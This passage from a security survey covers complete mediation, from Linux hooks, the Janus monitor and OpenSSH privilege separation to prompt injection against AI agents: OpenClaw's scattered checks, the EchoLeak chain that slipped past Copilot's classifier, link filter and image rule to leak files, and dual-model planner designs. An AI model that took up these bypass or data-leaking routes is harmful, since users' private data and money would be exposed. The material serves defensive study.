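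Leaving decisions to individual developers weakened another part of Linux. The kernel splits the administrator's power into 38 privileges so that a program can hold only the ones it needs. But developers required the same very broad privilege in 451 of 1,167 checks, so a program that needs to pass one of those checks often ends up with nearly full control.

Adding a check can create a flaw. Horn (2024) fixed such a flaw in the file-locking code where the 2002 audit had found a race. If a program closed a file at the wrong moment, the kernel had to undo a lock it had just made, which triggered a second check. A security module could allow the lock and then refuse its removal. This left the kernel with a record of a lock in memory it had already released, and Horn thought an attacker could probably use this to read any part of the kernel's memory. Only systems with an active security module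 were at risk.

The two audits show that a central decision does not guarantee complete enforcement, even when expert programmers place the checks. They don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many routes need a hook. But the common interface did help the auditors. PeX could start from a known list of 190 hooks, but had to discover many undocumented wrappers for the kernel's other permission checks. Android has less of this advantage because much of its enforcement is hard-coded in separate system services, as Gorski, Andow and colleagues (2019) found in *ACMiner*. They built a tool to compare the checks for consistency.

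### A single gate outside the kernel

To open a file or use the network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A monitor that intercepts these calls seems to achieve complete mediation with one enforcement point and no hooks that developers could forget to add. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes several years of trying to build such a monitor.

The tool, Janus, had two parts, a small module in the kernel and a separate monitoring process. When a confined program tried to open a file, the module paused it and notified the monitoring process, which compared the details of the call with the user's policy and replied. The module then let the call continue or returned an error. The policy and the decision were both in one place, and every system call of interest passed through the module.

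But the monitor did not always have the same information as the kernel. Suppose the policy lets a web server listen on port 80 with the network protocol TCP but not with UDP. Janus recorded the protocol of each socket, or connection point, when the program created it. A hostile program could create a UDP socket numbered 6 and a TCP socket numbered 7, close 7, and then call `dup2` to make 7 a duplicate of 6. Janus still had 7 recorded as TCP, so it let the program listen with UDP. Experienced Unix programmers had written Janus's code, and several other people had read it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite years later. The fix was to get the protocol from the kernel instead of keeping a second record.

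Fresh information can also go out of date before the kernel uses it. In one of Garfinkel's examples, a program is allowed to write to `/tmp/foo` and `/tmp/bar` but only to read `/tmp/baz`. At first, `foo` is a symbolic link to `bar`. The program tries to open `foo` for writing, and Janus follows the link and approves. Before the kernel opens the file, a second process changes the link to point to `baz`, and the program gets write access to a file it is only allowed to read.

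Garfinkel goes through three attempts to close this hole by forbidding certain calls:

| Rule | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Programs may not create links to restricted files | Such links may already exist, and other programs can create them |
| Programs may not create or rename links | Renaming a directory can change where a link inside it leads |
| Programs may not open a file through a link | The option that blocks links examines only the last part of the path, and any earlier directory may be a link |

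Even the text of a request can change after it is checked. A file name sits in the program's memory until the kernel copies it, so another process that shares this memory can replace `/tmp/foo` with the name of the password file. Janus prevented this by copying such arguments into kernel memory first and using that copy for both the check and the operation. The code for this took up about a quarter of its kernel module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines.

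A program can gain access to a file without opening it, because Unix lets one process pass an open file to another. If one confined program may read secrets and a second may use the network, the first can pass a secret file to the second, which can send it out, without either program opening anything its own policy forbids. Refusing a call can also do harm. Many programs start with full privileges and give them up by calling `setuid`. Garfinkel found several that never checked whether the call had succeeded, so if a monitor denied it, they kept running with full privileges.

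Other tools had the same difficulties as Janus. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson demonstrated attacks on three of them that exploited race conditions. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) analyzed the best current interception methods and found that earlier ones could not reliably catch every system call. Monitors that watch an AI agent at the system-call level face the same problems.

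A check has to examine the same object that the operation will use, with no second lookup in between. Moving the check into the kernel does not guarantee this, because the file-locking race happened there.

### Splitting the program in two

Both the hooks and Janus let a program keep its privileges and try to catch each misuse of them. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) instead removed most of the privileges from OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer over the internet. For every connection, OpenSSH had run a process with full administrator privileges that read whatever a stranger sent. A single programming error in that process could give the stranger control of the machine.

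The login server runs as two processes, a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child that handles all the network traffic. The child runs under an otherwise unused identity and has access only to an empty directory in place of the file system. When it needs something that requires privilege, such as a password check, it must send the monitor a request. The monitor keeps a table of the requests it will accept at each stage of the login, and some are valid only once. If the child sends anything else, the monitor shuts down. The child never receives the server's private key. It sends the monitor a value to sign and gets back only the signature. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with that user's ordinary rights.

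The change was fairly cheap. The researchers altered about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. They then counted how much of the code, including the outside libraries it used, still ran with privilege:

| Code | Lines without privilege | Lines with privilege |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH itself | 10,360 | 3,403 |
| OpenSSL (cryptography) | 3,138 | 4,109 |
| zlib (compression) | 4,091 | 0 |
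| S/Key (one-time passwords) | 0 | 879 |
| Total | 17,589 (67.7%) | 8,391 (32.3%) |

Provos and colleagues make a back-of-the-envelope estimate that, if errors occur evenly throughout the code, about two thirds of them no longer give an attacker extra privileges. This may well be too cautious, because the unprivileged part includes the code that reads a stranger's messages, where an attacker can most easily reach an error. They also examined five serious flaws found in OpenSSH or its libraries, some of them unknown when the work began. The new design would have contained all five, including one in zlib that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found.

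The design achieves complete mediation differently from the Linux hooks. The kernel takes away the child's right to perform operations that should go through the monitor, so if a programmer forgets to call the monitor, the operation fails. Nobody has to find every place in the child that needs a call.

OpenSSH's monitor also has information that a tool outside the application lacks. Janus, for example, can't detect whether a user has logged in, so it must always permit whatever a logged-in user might need. The monitor checks the password itself and can refuse those operations until the check succeeds. This is a good argument for putting some decisions inside the application, where the facts they depend on are available.

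A compromised child can still attack other machines on the local network or use up the computer's resources. It can also send malformed requests to look for an error in the monitor, so the researchers kept the number of request types small and recommended auditing the interface carefully. The monitor is 900 lines, but the code that runs with privilege is more than nine times as large, so checking it against Anderson's third condition still means reading a lot of code.

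### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A monitor can check every access and apply its rules correctly, and the wrong thing can still happen. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates a program into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX.

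Tymshare's staff also wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in another file in SYSX, which meant giving it permission to write to files in that directory. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Customers had no right to change that file, but one of them ran the compiler and gave `(SYSX)BILL` as the name of the debugging file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills with debugging output.

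UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, traces the error to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler could write to the customer's files because the customer had run it, and to the company's files because the administrator had allowed it. When it opened a file by name, the request didn't show which authority it was using. The compiler could have checked whether the customer was allowed to write to the named file. But every privileged program that accepts a file name would need a similar check, so the trust boundary would again be scattered across programs. Someone could also change what the name refers to between the check and the write.

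Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. The customer opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a ticket for it instead of a file name. The compiler writes the statistics with a separate ticket of its own. A customer who can't open the billing file can't pass the compiler a ticket for it. The 38 Linux privileges are also called capabilities, but each permits a kind of action rather than the use of a particular object.

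A Unix file descriptor, a handle to one open file, is close to a capability. When a logged-in user needs a terminal, OpenSSH's monitor opens it and passes the descriptor to the child process, which could not have opened the terminal itself. Garfinkel had to treat descriptor passing as a way around Janus, because Janus checked the opening of a file, and the process that opened it could then pass the descriptor to another. Passing on such a handle is safe only if the policy takes into account who might receive it.

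Capabilities spread out decisions about who may use what, since anyone who holds a capability can usually share it. But they still depend on a central part of the system to stop programs from forging capabilities. Anderson noted that the Burroughs 6700, a computer of the time, left some of its descriptors where users' programs could reach them, which made it very hard to be sure that a hostile programmer had not altered them.

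In the invoice example, the bank tool could issue a ticket whenever the user adds a supplier and reject any payment without one. A payment to the false account number would then fail because that account has no ticket. But if the assistant holds tickets for every supplier, an email could still lead it to pay the wrong one. To prevent that, the program that starts the task would have to choose the ticket for this morning's supplier before the assistant reads the email, and give the assistant only that ticket.

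## What goes wrong when every part of an agent checks its own input?

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) found in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that each part of OpenClaw decides separately which senders, commands and addresses to trust. Researchers filed hundreds of security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) against OpenClaw in early 2026, so it is an unusually well-documented case of a scattered trust boundary.

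### Five kinds of sanitizer

The simplest sanitizer is a pattern check, which compares text with a list. A denylist blocks anything on the list, and an allowlist blocks anything not on it. KimiClaw, a hosted service built on OpenClaw, has a denylist. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that KimiClaw's web page refuses to send a message that contains certain terms, such as the path of a sensitive system file.

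A denylist protects only what someone remembered to put on it. *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in the public OSV vulnerability database, concerns OpenClaw's denylist of settings that the model must not change. The list wasn't updated as OpenClaw gained settings, so a model under an attacker's influence could change how the agent ran commands or forwarded credentials. In version 2026.4.23, the developers switched to an allowlist of settings that the model may change. If they forget an entry now, the model can't change a harmless setting, which is inconvenient but doesn't make the agent less safe.

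Allowlists have trouble with shell commands because the shell does its own parsing. OpenClaw's allowlist inferred from a command's text which program would run. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three ways this went wrong: the shell joined lines that the checker had treated differently, one program could act as many others, and a program accepted abbreviations of options that the checker blocked only when spelled out. They suggest passing the program and its arguments to the operating system as separate values, without a shell. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection in essentially the same way.

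A classifier is a model trained to flag text that looks like an injection. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, uses one to screen the emails it reads. A classifier can catch wordings that nobody has listed, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes.

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the main model can tell it apart. In the simplest version described in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), the developer puts a symbol before and after a document and tells the model not to obey anything between them. Another version repeats a marker throughout the document. Google tried this for Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases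 that trigger an injection, and would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. That fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that genuine role tags hardly change how a model classifies a passage.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) proposes a second, "moderator" model that scans the main model's input and output, flags instructions that did not come from the user, and removes them or asks for confirmation. The moderator also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it with injected instructions too. Deleting text can also damage ordinary data, as happened to the file title "Help me" in tests by Chen and colleagues.

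The last kind validates a tool's arguments just before the tool runs. OpenClaw can run tools inside a Docker container, which is meant to isolate them from the rest of the computer. It originally passed requested settings to Docker unchecked, so a request could share sensitive folders with the container and undo the isolation. The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. It converts each folder's path to a standard form, then rejects the path if it is on a blocked list or contains a folder that is. Because this check runs where the path is used, it applies whichever route the path took. But the list of blocked folders is another denylist that someone has to maintain.

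The OpenClaw advisories mostly record a more basic problem than adaptive attacks, in which a check tested the wrong thing or was missing altogether.

### 470 advisories against one agent

Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They sorted the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw, and separately listed the attack stages at which someone could exploit each part. For selected flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix.

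| Where the flaw was | February snapshot | Full set, April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messaging adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Rules for shell commands | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| The model's context | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
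| Host system, model provider, other agents | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The detailed case studies use the February figures. That snapshot's count of 190 advisories is a little puzzling, because the timeline in the same work counts 73 by February 16 and 223 by the end of the month.

The researchers' main conclusion is that OpenClaw made trust decisions separately in each layer, and often at each call site (each place in the code that calls a function). No single rule applied across all the layers. Programmers also tended to write each part as if its input came from a friendly source.

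Some routes had no check. One skill in the public registry was disguised as a tool for financial data. OpenClaw gave the skill's text the same level of trust as the operator's instructions, and the agent passed on the skill's advice to install a helper program, which was malware. The rules for shell commands never applied because the user ran the program by hand.

These counts depend heavily on who was looking. A single coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, and OpenClaw's sudden popularity then attracted many more researchers. The counts also depend on what the maintainers consider a flaw. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator per gateway and says that the software does not protect hostile users from one another. Another OpenClaw page has sections headed "Not vulnerabilities by design" and "Common findings closed as no-action". That view of flaws may partly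 explain why only 11 advisories concern the model's context. Advisories usually describe faults that a programmer can patch, which excludes a model's general tendency to follow a stranger's instructions.

Other records give different proportions. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw and assigned them 521 labels from a standard list of software weaknesses. Access control accounted for 35.3% of the labels and injection, defined broadly, for 16.7%. The paper treats these as reports of concerns, many from ordinary users, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

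The same errors occur outside OpenClaw. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 advisories for many packages that use language models. Traditional injection flaws, such as code and command injection, were the largest group, and the study found no weakness specific to language models.

None of these records covers an equivalent agent with centralized checks that people searched for flaws as thoroughly as OpenClaw. They can show how scattered checks fail, but not how many of the 470 flaws a central design would have avoided or how many new ones it would have introduced.

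### Fifteen adapters and one repeated mistake

An adapter connects OpenClaw to a messaging service, such as Telegram or Slack. The operator lists the people who may give the agent orders, and the adapter checks each sender against the list. OpenClaw had 15 adapters, which developers had written separately, and the February snapshot contains 35 advisories about them. Thirteen describe adapters that identified the sender by a name the sender could change.

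On Nextcloud Talk, for example, every account has a permanent ID and a display name that its owner can change. The adapter accepted a match on either one, so anyone could get past the list of approved users by taking an approved person's display name. Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets its owner choose a username. If an approved user gave up their username, whoever claimed it next would have inherited the right to command the agent.

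OpenClaw's automated tests did not catch this. One of them checked that the Telegram adapter let approved usernames through, so the developers had recorded the flaw as intended behavior. The fix removed username matching and reversed the test's expected result. The developers also had to supply a tool that replaced usernames in existing lists with account numbers, so that the update would not lock out legitimate users. PHP's developers faced a similar difficulty when they removed magic quotes.

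Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws. They did not test this, but it is plausible because the platforms already documented which identifiers were permanent, and the repairs examined in the paper only deleted the comparison with the changeable name.

However, the researchers infer from the Nextcloud code that its developers accepted display names on purpose, as a convenience. If the developer of a shared function had made the same choice, all 15 adapters would have been vulnerable at once, although one repair would then have fixed them all.

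The design of the shared function also matters. As the researchers describe the architecture, the adapters already used allowlists in a common file, but each adapter chose which field to compare. Their proposed function would instead take the whole message and extract the sender's identity itself. The adapters would no longer choose the field, but somebody would still have to tell the function which field is permanent on each of the 15 services.

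A later flaw shows that a shared rule could easily have been incomplete. NixOS's *OpenClaw 2026.3.22 < 2026.6.6 Authorization Bypass via WhatsApp Group IDs*, an entry in a Linux distribution's security tracker, reports that a WhatsApp group's ID could satisfy a list meant for senders with elevated rights. Suwansathit and colleagues say the correct design depends only on whether the platform assigns the identifier permanently or the user can change it. A group's ID would probably pass that test, but it identifies the group, not the person who sent the message.

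Ten more advisories concern adapters that failed to verify that a message came from the messaging service. One adapter had an option to skip the verification, which its documentation called "less secure". For this problem, the researchers recommend a central set of tests that every adapter must pass, with each adapter keeping its own verification code.

An attacker needs only one weak adapter. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, measured a similar effect with several agents working in parallel. The probability that an attack compromised the system rose from 0.24 with one agent to 0.86 with seven, when the system carried out any action that even one agent proposed. If the agents failed independently, the probability with seven would be 1 − 0.76^7, or about 0.85, so the earlier arithmetic for 40 routes describes this case well. The adapters'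 errors were much less independent, which made them easier to find, because anyone who had seen the mistake in one adapter knew what to look for in the next.

### The gateway had the most flaws

OpenClaw's gateway, a central part, had the most advisories, 121 of the 470. It authenticates connections and carries messages between the adapters, the agent and the process that runs commands on the user's machine. Seven of its advisories were critical and 47 were high severity, more in both classes than for any other part. The 15 adapters averaged about eight advisories each. A flaw in the gateway also tends to do more damage, because an attacker who controls it can reach everything connected to it.

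This is evidence against simply routing everything through one component. But the gateway mainly centralized message delivery. It checked who was connecting and which functions that caller could use, but it did not decide whether a request that began with a stranger's message should be able to run a command.

Three of the flaws show the difference. Code that sent messages accepted a gateway address chosen by the agent. Code that handled tool calls would open an authenticated connection to such an address, which could hand the gateway's access token to an outsider. The gateway also let anyone with a valid token change the rules for approving commands, through the same function that ran ordinary commands. The advisories rated each flaw moderate or high on its own, but together the flaws gave an attacker a path from a model's tool call to full control of the user's machine. According to Suwansathit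 and colleagues, each assumption was reasonable within its own part of the system, and the path existed because no enforcement point had information about the whole path.

They therefore recommend one policy boundary for requests between layers. For each command, it would check whether the originator, such as the operator, the agent or another session, may run it with those arguments. This would catch combinations that local repairs miss. But building it into the existing gateway would put the most important decision in the component with the most known flaws. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify is a good reason to put the decision in a separate component and let the gateway only enforce it.

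### Searching for missing checks

Anyone who keeps a scattered boundary needs a way to find its gaps. Zhang and colleagues built ClawAudit for this purpose, basing it on the five boundaries described earlier. They started with 602 OpenClaw advisories published up to May 15, 2026, and kept 446 for which they had the vulnerable source code. Many of these also fall within the period of the 470-advisory study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

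The researchers wrote their rules using only the 229 advisories from before April 1. They then tested the rules once on the 217 later ones. They used two existing analysis programs, Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, and CodeQL, which can also follow some relationships between functions:

| Program | Later advisories found with general rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
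| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The figures for the earlier advisories were similar, at 65.5% and 79.0%. OpenClaw's programmers evidently kept leaving out the same kinds of check. For example, some code followed symbolic links out of the folder it should have stayed in, a problem Garfinkel had encountered with Janus. Across the earlier and later advisories combined, Semgrep's general rules found none of 15 such flaws, and the added rules found 13.

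The test was lenient, however, because it counted an advisory as found if the program raised any warning in any file the repair had changed, even one about something else. It also had no comparison set of files without known flaws. When the researchers ran the tool on a current copy of OpenClaw, Semgrep gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. They inspected 25 from each, and only three (12%) in each sample were correct. Rules that raise so many false alarms will sometimes flag the right file by luck. An appendix counts only 365 advisories with a link to a repair, which is hard to reconcile with the 446 in the test.

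Scattering the checks causes some of the false alarms. The tool often warns when it finds a risky operation with no check in the same function, but programmers often put the check in a separate helper module that the rules miss. ClawAudit had to recognize many checks by their names, whereas PeX could start from Linux's standard hooks. CodeQL did better than Semgrep when a function called a named helper, and it found 83% of the advisories about missing authorization, compared with Semgrep's 67%.

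Both programs were weak on incomplete denylists, finding six and eight of 16. Code with an incomplete list looks just like code with a complete one, so an auditor needs a separate statement of what the list should contain to find the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring such policies from patches, configuration files and existing permission checks. A written central policy would supply part of this information directly, even if individual tools still enforced it.

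### Three filters in a row

While the OpenClaw flaws mostly came from checks that each guarded a different route, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved layered checks on a single route. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and the company's files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider's email could make it leak confidential data when an employee later asked a question, even if the employee clicked on nothing. They reported this to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and said it had no evidence that attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the case from public accounts without running their own tests.

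The attack had to get past three checks:

| Check | What it should have stopped | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | Emails containing instructions for Copilot | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Filter on Copilot's reply | Links to outside websites | The filter removed one way of writing a link but not another |
| Browser rule for images | Images from unapproved websites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites |

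The user didn't have to click anything in the last step because the program that displays Copilot's reply loads images automatically, and the image's address contained the stolen data.

The researchers could look for a way around each check in turn and combine the results, even though the checks used different methods and failed for different reasons, as designers of layered checks usually hope. The middle failure also resembles the sanitizer errors in web applications, since the filter and the program that displayed the reply used different rules for what counts as a link.

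None of the three checks decided whether an outsider's email should influence an answer that draws on confidential files. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They would let Copilot use such email only when the user explicitly asks. This rule doesn't depend on recognizing an injection, but it would make Copilot less useful to an employee whose project involves an outside supplier.

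*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack as an extended version of a data-leaking attack already seen in a dozen products. Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out.

Reddy and Gujral's proposed rule would break up this combination, but Copilot would have to apply it before mixing the email with the company's files. By the time the reply reached the link filter, it was a single piece of text with nothing to show which words an outsider had influenced.

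## How does a privileged planner keep untrusted text away from decisions?

In the EchoLeak attack, the same model read the outsider's email, had access to the company's files, and wrote the reply. Almost two years before Aim Security reported the attack, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting such work between two models. A privileged planner takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and has no tools. Willison assumes that hostile text may take over the quarantined model at any moment, so the design doesn't depend on that model resisting injections.

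An ordinary program, the controller, connects the two. It runs the tools, stores each result under a name such as `$VAR1`, and gives the planner only the name. The planner can use that name in a later call, and the controller substitutes the stored value when it runs the call. OpenSSH similarly gives no special privileges to the process that reads a stranger's messages.

### The invoice, message by message

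Suppose the assistant that has to pay the supplier's invoice works this way:

| Step | What happens | What the planner receives | What the quarantined model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the assistant to pay this morning's invoice and confirm payment | The whole request | Nothing |
| 2 | The planner requests the email, and the controller stores its text and the PDF's as `$VAR1` | Notice that `$VAR1` is ready | Nothing |
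| 3 | The planner asks for the account number and amount in `$VAR1`, and the controller inserts the text into the question | Nothing new | The question and the full text of the email and PDF |
| 4 | The quarantined model answers, and the controller stores the account number as `$VAR2` and the amount as `$VAR3` | Notice that `$VAR2` and `$VAR3` are ready | Nothing new |
| 5 | The planner requests a payment of `$VAR3` to `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the values and calls the bank | Notice that the payment went through | Nothing |
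| 6 | The planner writes a one-line confirmation as a reply to `$VAR1`, and the controller sends it | Notice that the reply went out | Nothing |

If the PDF contains an instruction to make a second transfer, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't call the bank. The planner requests one payment regardless of the PDF's text.

The planner makes the decisions and the controller enforces the separation, but the people who build the controller must ensure that every route passes through it. For example, the bank might reject the payment with an error message that quotes the invoice's reference line. If the controller forwards that message, the planner reads the attacker's text. Willison worried that a programmer adding a feature would make this kind of mistake and waste all the effort spent on the other protections. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) closes this route back to the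 planner by calling it only once per request and never returning results or errors to it.

Some "dual-LLM" systems leave out the essential rule that the planner must not read text a stranger could have shaped. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defense in which the quarantined model summarizes each tool's result and the planner reads the summary. The quarantined model therefore acts only as a sanitizer. Its instructions tell it not to reproduce anything that looks like a prompt, but an injection may lead it to ignore them.

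The user also reads untrusted text whenever the controller displays a stored value. In Willison's example, an injection makes the quarantined model encode the private data in its prompt and ask the user to paste the result into a website. Links and images need restrictions too, because an image's address can carry data out, as it did in EchoLeak. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and less pleasant to use, but he had no better one to offer at the time.

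### Six patterns and what an injection can still do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the dual-model design among six patterns for agents that do a limited range of tasks:

| Pattern | How it limits hostile text | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Select the wrong permitted action, if the user pastes hostile text into the request |
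| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and another component combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted data only by name | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
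| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step that reads the request, or enter through retrieved data |

In plan-then-execute, unlike the dual-model pattern, the same model may plan and later read the tools' results. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to a fixed address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can rewrite the email's entire contents.

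How much protection this gives depends on the tools in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Some requests also don't name the recipients. If the user wants to notify "my regular collaborators" of a vacation, the plan has to loop over a list that doesn't exist yet, and untrusted data may influence who is on it.

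Map-reduce limits the damage better when the documents are independent. For example, an agent collecting this month's invoices can have a separate model answer yes or no for each file. A hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, just as a fake invoice can, but it can't affect the answer about any other file.

In the dual-model pattern, the damage an injection can do depends on what the quarantined model has access to and who receives its output. If the model drafts a reply to a stranger using the user's other emails, an injection can make it hide confidential details in the draft as non-printing characters, or add a new injection aimed at a coworker's assistant. The planner passes the draft on without reading it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore assumes that the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer, and that the answer may depend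 on everything in the query, including secrets. Under that assumption, the planner should give the quarantined model no more private data than the question requires.

A planner that commits to every step in advance can't respond to what it finds. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) presented an early solution, f-secure, in which the planner chooses one step at a time but sees only trusted results. A rule-based executor runs each step, and a security monitor decides which parts of the output the planner may read. For instance, a user asks the agent to read the emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. Two emails come from coworkers the user trusts and a third comes from an attacker. The monitor shows the planner the first two and withholds the third, which the planner can refer to only by its step number.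 If a step combines trusted and untrusted data, the monitor treats the result as untrusted.

Wu and colleagues proved that under this design the probability of any sequence of steps depends only on trusted information. But Girrens and Wang point out that f-secure doesn't check the origin of the arguments in every tool call, so a step the planner chose correctly can still act on an attacker's data.

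### The account number can still change

Step 4 of the invoice example has this weakness. The quarantined model may return the attacker's account number because of an injection, or simply because the attacker wrote that number in the usual place. The planner then correctly requests one payment, and the controller sends the money to the attacker. Girrens and Wang use nearly the same case to show that a correct plan is not enough. The planner's isolation also removes one chance of catching the error, because the planner can't compare the number with last month's.

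How serious an injection is depends partly on what the agent's behaviour is compared with. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) compares an agent that obeys injections with a reference agent that has the same plan but never obeys them. One invoice tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, another to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, and a third to delete an email afterwards. Dongol counts the extra payment and the deletion as breaches, because no invoice could make the reference agent do either. Changing the payee is not a breach by this standard, because a forged invoice with Mallory in the payee field would make the reference agent send the same payment.

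This is a sensible way to isolate what prompt injection adds, though the user loses the money either way. It also lets the attacker write the entire invoice. A real attacker may control only part of one, such as a customer comment that the supplier's software prints at the bottom. That attacker can't change the payee field, but an injection in the comment could change which payee the quarantined model extracts.

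The controller can check `$VAR2` against the user's supplier list before it calls the bank, as in the centralized build described earlier. CaMeL goes further and labels every value. In 2025, Willison added a note crediting the CaMeL paper with identifying a potential flaw in the 2023 proposal.

Memory needs similar care. In Girrens and Wang's example, the user asks the agent on Monday to keep an invoice's details and on Tuesday to pay it. On Tuesday, SPA shows the planner only a description of the stored item. The account number stays hidden until the payment step, when SPA retrieves it with its original label. The planner can reuse Monday's work without reading the hostile text, and the number doesn't become trusted just because the agent saved it.

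### Passing numbers and choices to the planner

Some tasks are impossible if the planner learns nothing from untrusted data. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict dual-agent design on 232 software bugs. The agent that read the bug report could send nothing to the agent that edited the code, and the system fixed none of the bugs.

Willison had already allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can verify that the output is one of those categories and pass it to the planner. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this exception. It lets the quarantined model send the planner integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. For any other text, the planner sees only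 a variable name.

These types are safer because an attacker can't phrase an instruction in them. Two scores from 0 to 10 allow 121 combinations, so a developer could examine every message that might reach the planner. A free-text message of 100 characters allows about 10^198, and nobody can write a rule that separates the harmless ones from the instructions. Jacob and colleagues also keep lists of values short, because an attacker could encode text in a long list. For example, 72, 101 and 108 are the standard character codes for "Hel". A single integer with hundreds of digits could probably carry a coded sentence too, so limiting integers to a narrow range is safer than accepting any integer.

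They tried the method on three agents whose planners need information from strangers:

| Agent | What reaches the planner | Tasks completed, without and with the defense | Attack success, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Scores from 0 to 10 for each review's support and relevance | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | Meeting times chosen from fixed slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
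| Bug fixing | Type and scope of the bug, and numbers for the relevant files and lines | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The shopping agent uses the median review score, so one hostile review among many has little influence. In the calendar agent, the planner compares the suggested times with the user's calendar, and a separate model writes the reply. The meeting description goes into the calendar as a variable that the planner never reads.

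The bug-fixing agent needed the most complex design. The quarantined model reads the report and explores the code, then picks one of about 50 kinds of bug and lists suspicious regions by file and line number. A planner sees only this output and writes three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has read the report, chooses the best plan but returns only that plan's number. Even so, the agent fixed far fewer bugs than the unprotected one, because much of the useful information in a bug report is explanation in ordinary language, which the planner never sees.

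Each agent faced only one fixed injection text, so the zeros in the last column are weak evidence on their own. The stronger argument is that the injected sentence cannot reach the planner, although false information still can. A hostile bug report can point to the wrong lines, and a group of fake reviews can move the median. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection.

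A restricted type can still let an attack through. In the invoice example, an account number is an integer, so the attacker's number would pass the type check. It would be better for the quarantined model to pick a name from the user's supplier list and for the controller to look up the account there. An injection could then select the wrong supplier or inflate the amount, but it couldn't send money to an account the user had never entered.

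### Letting some free text through

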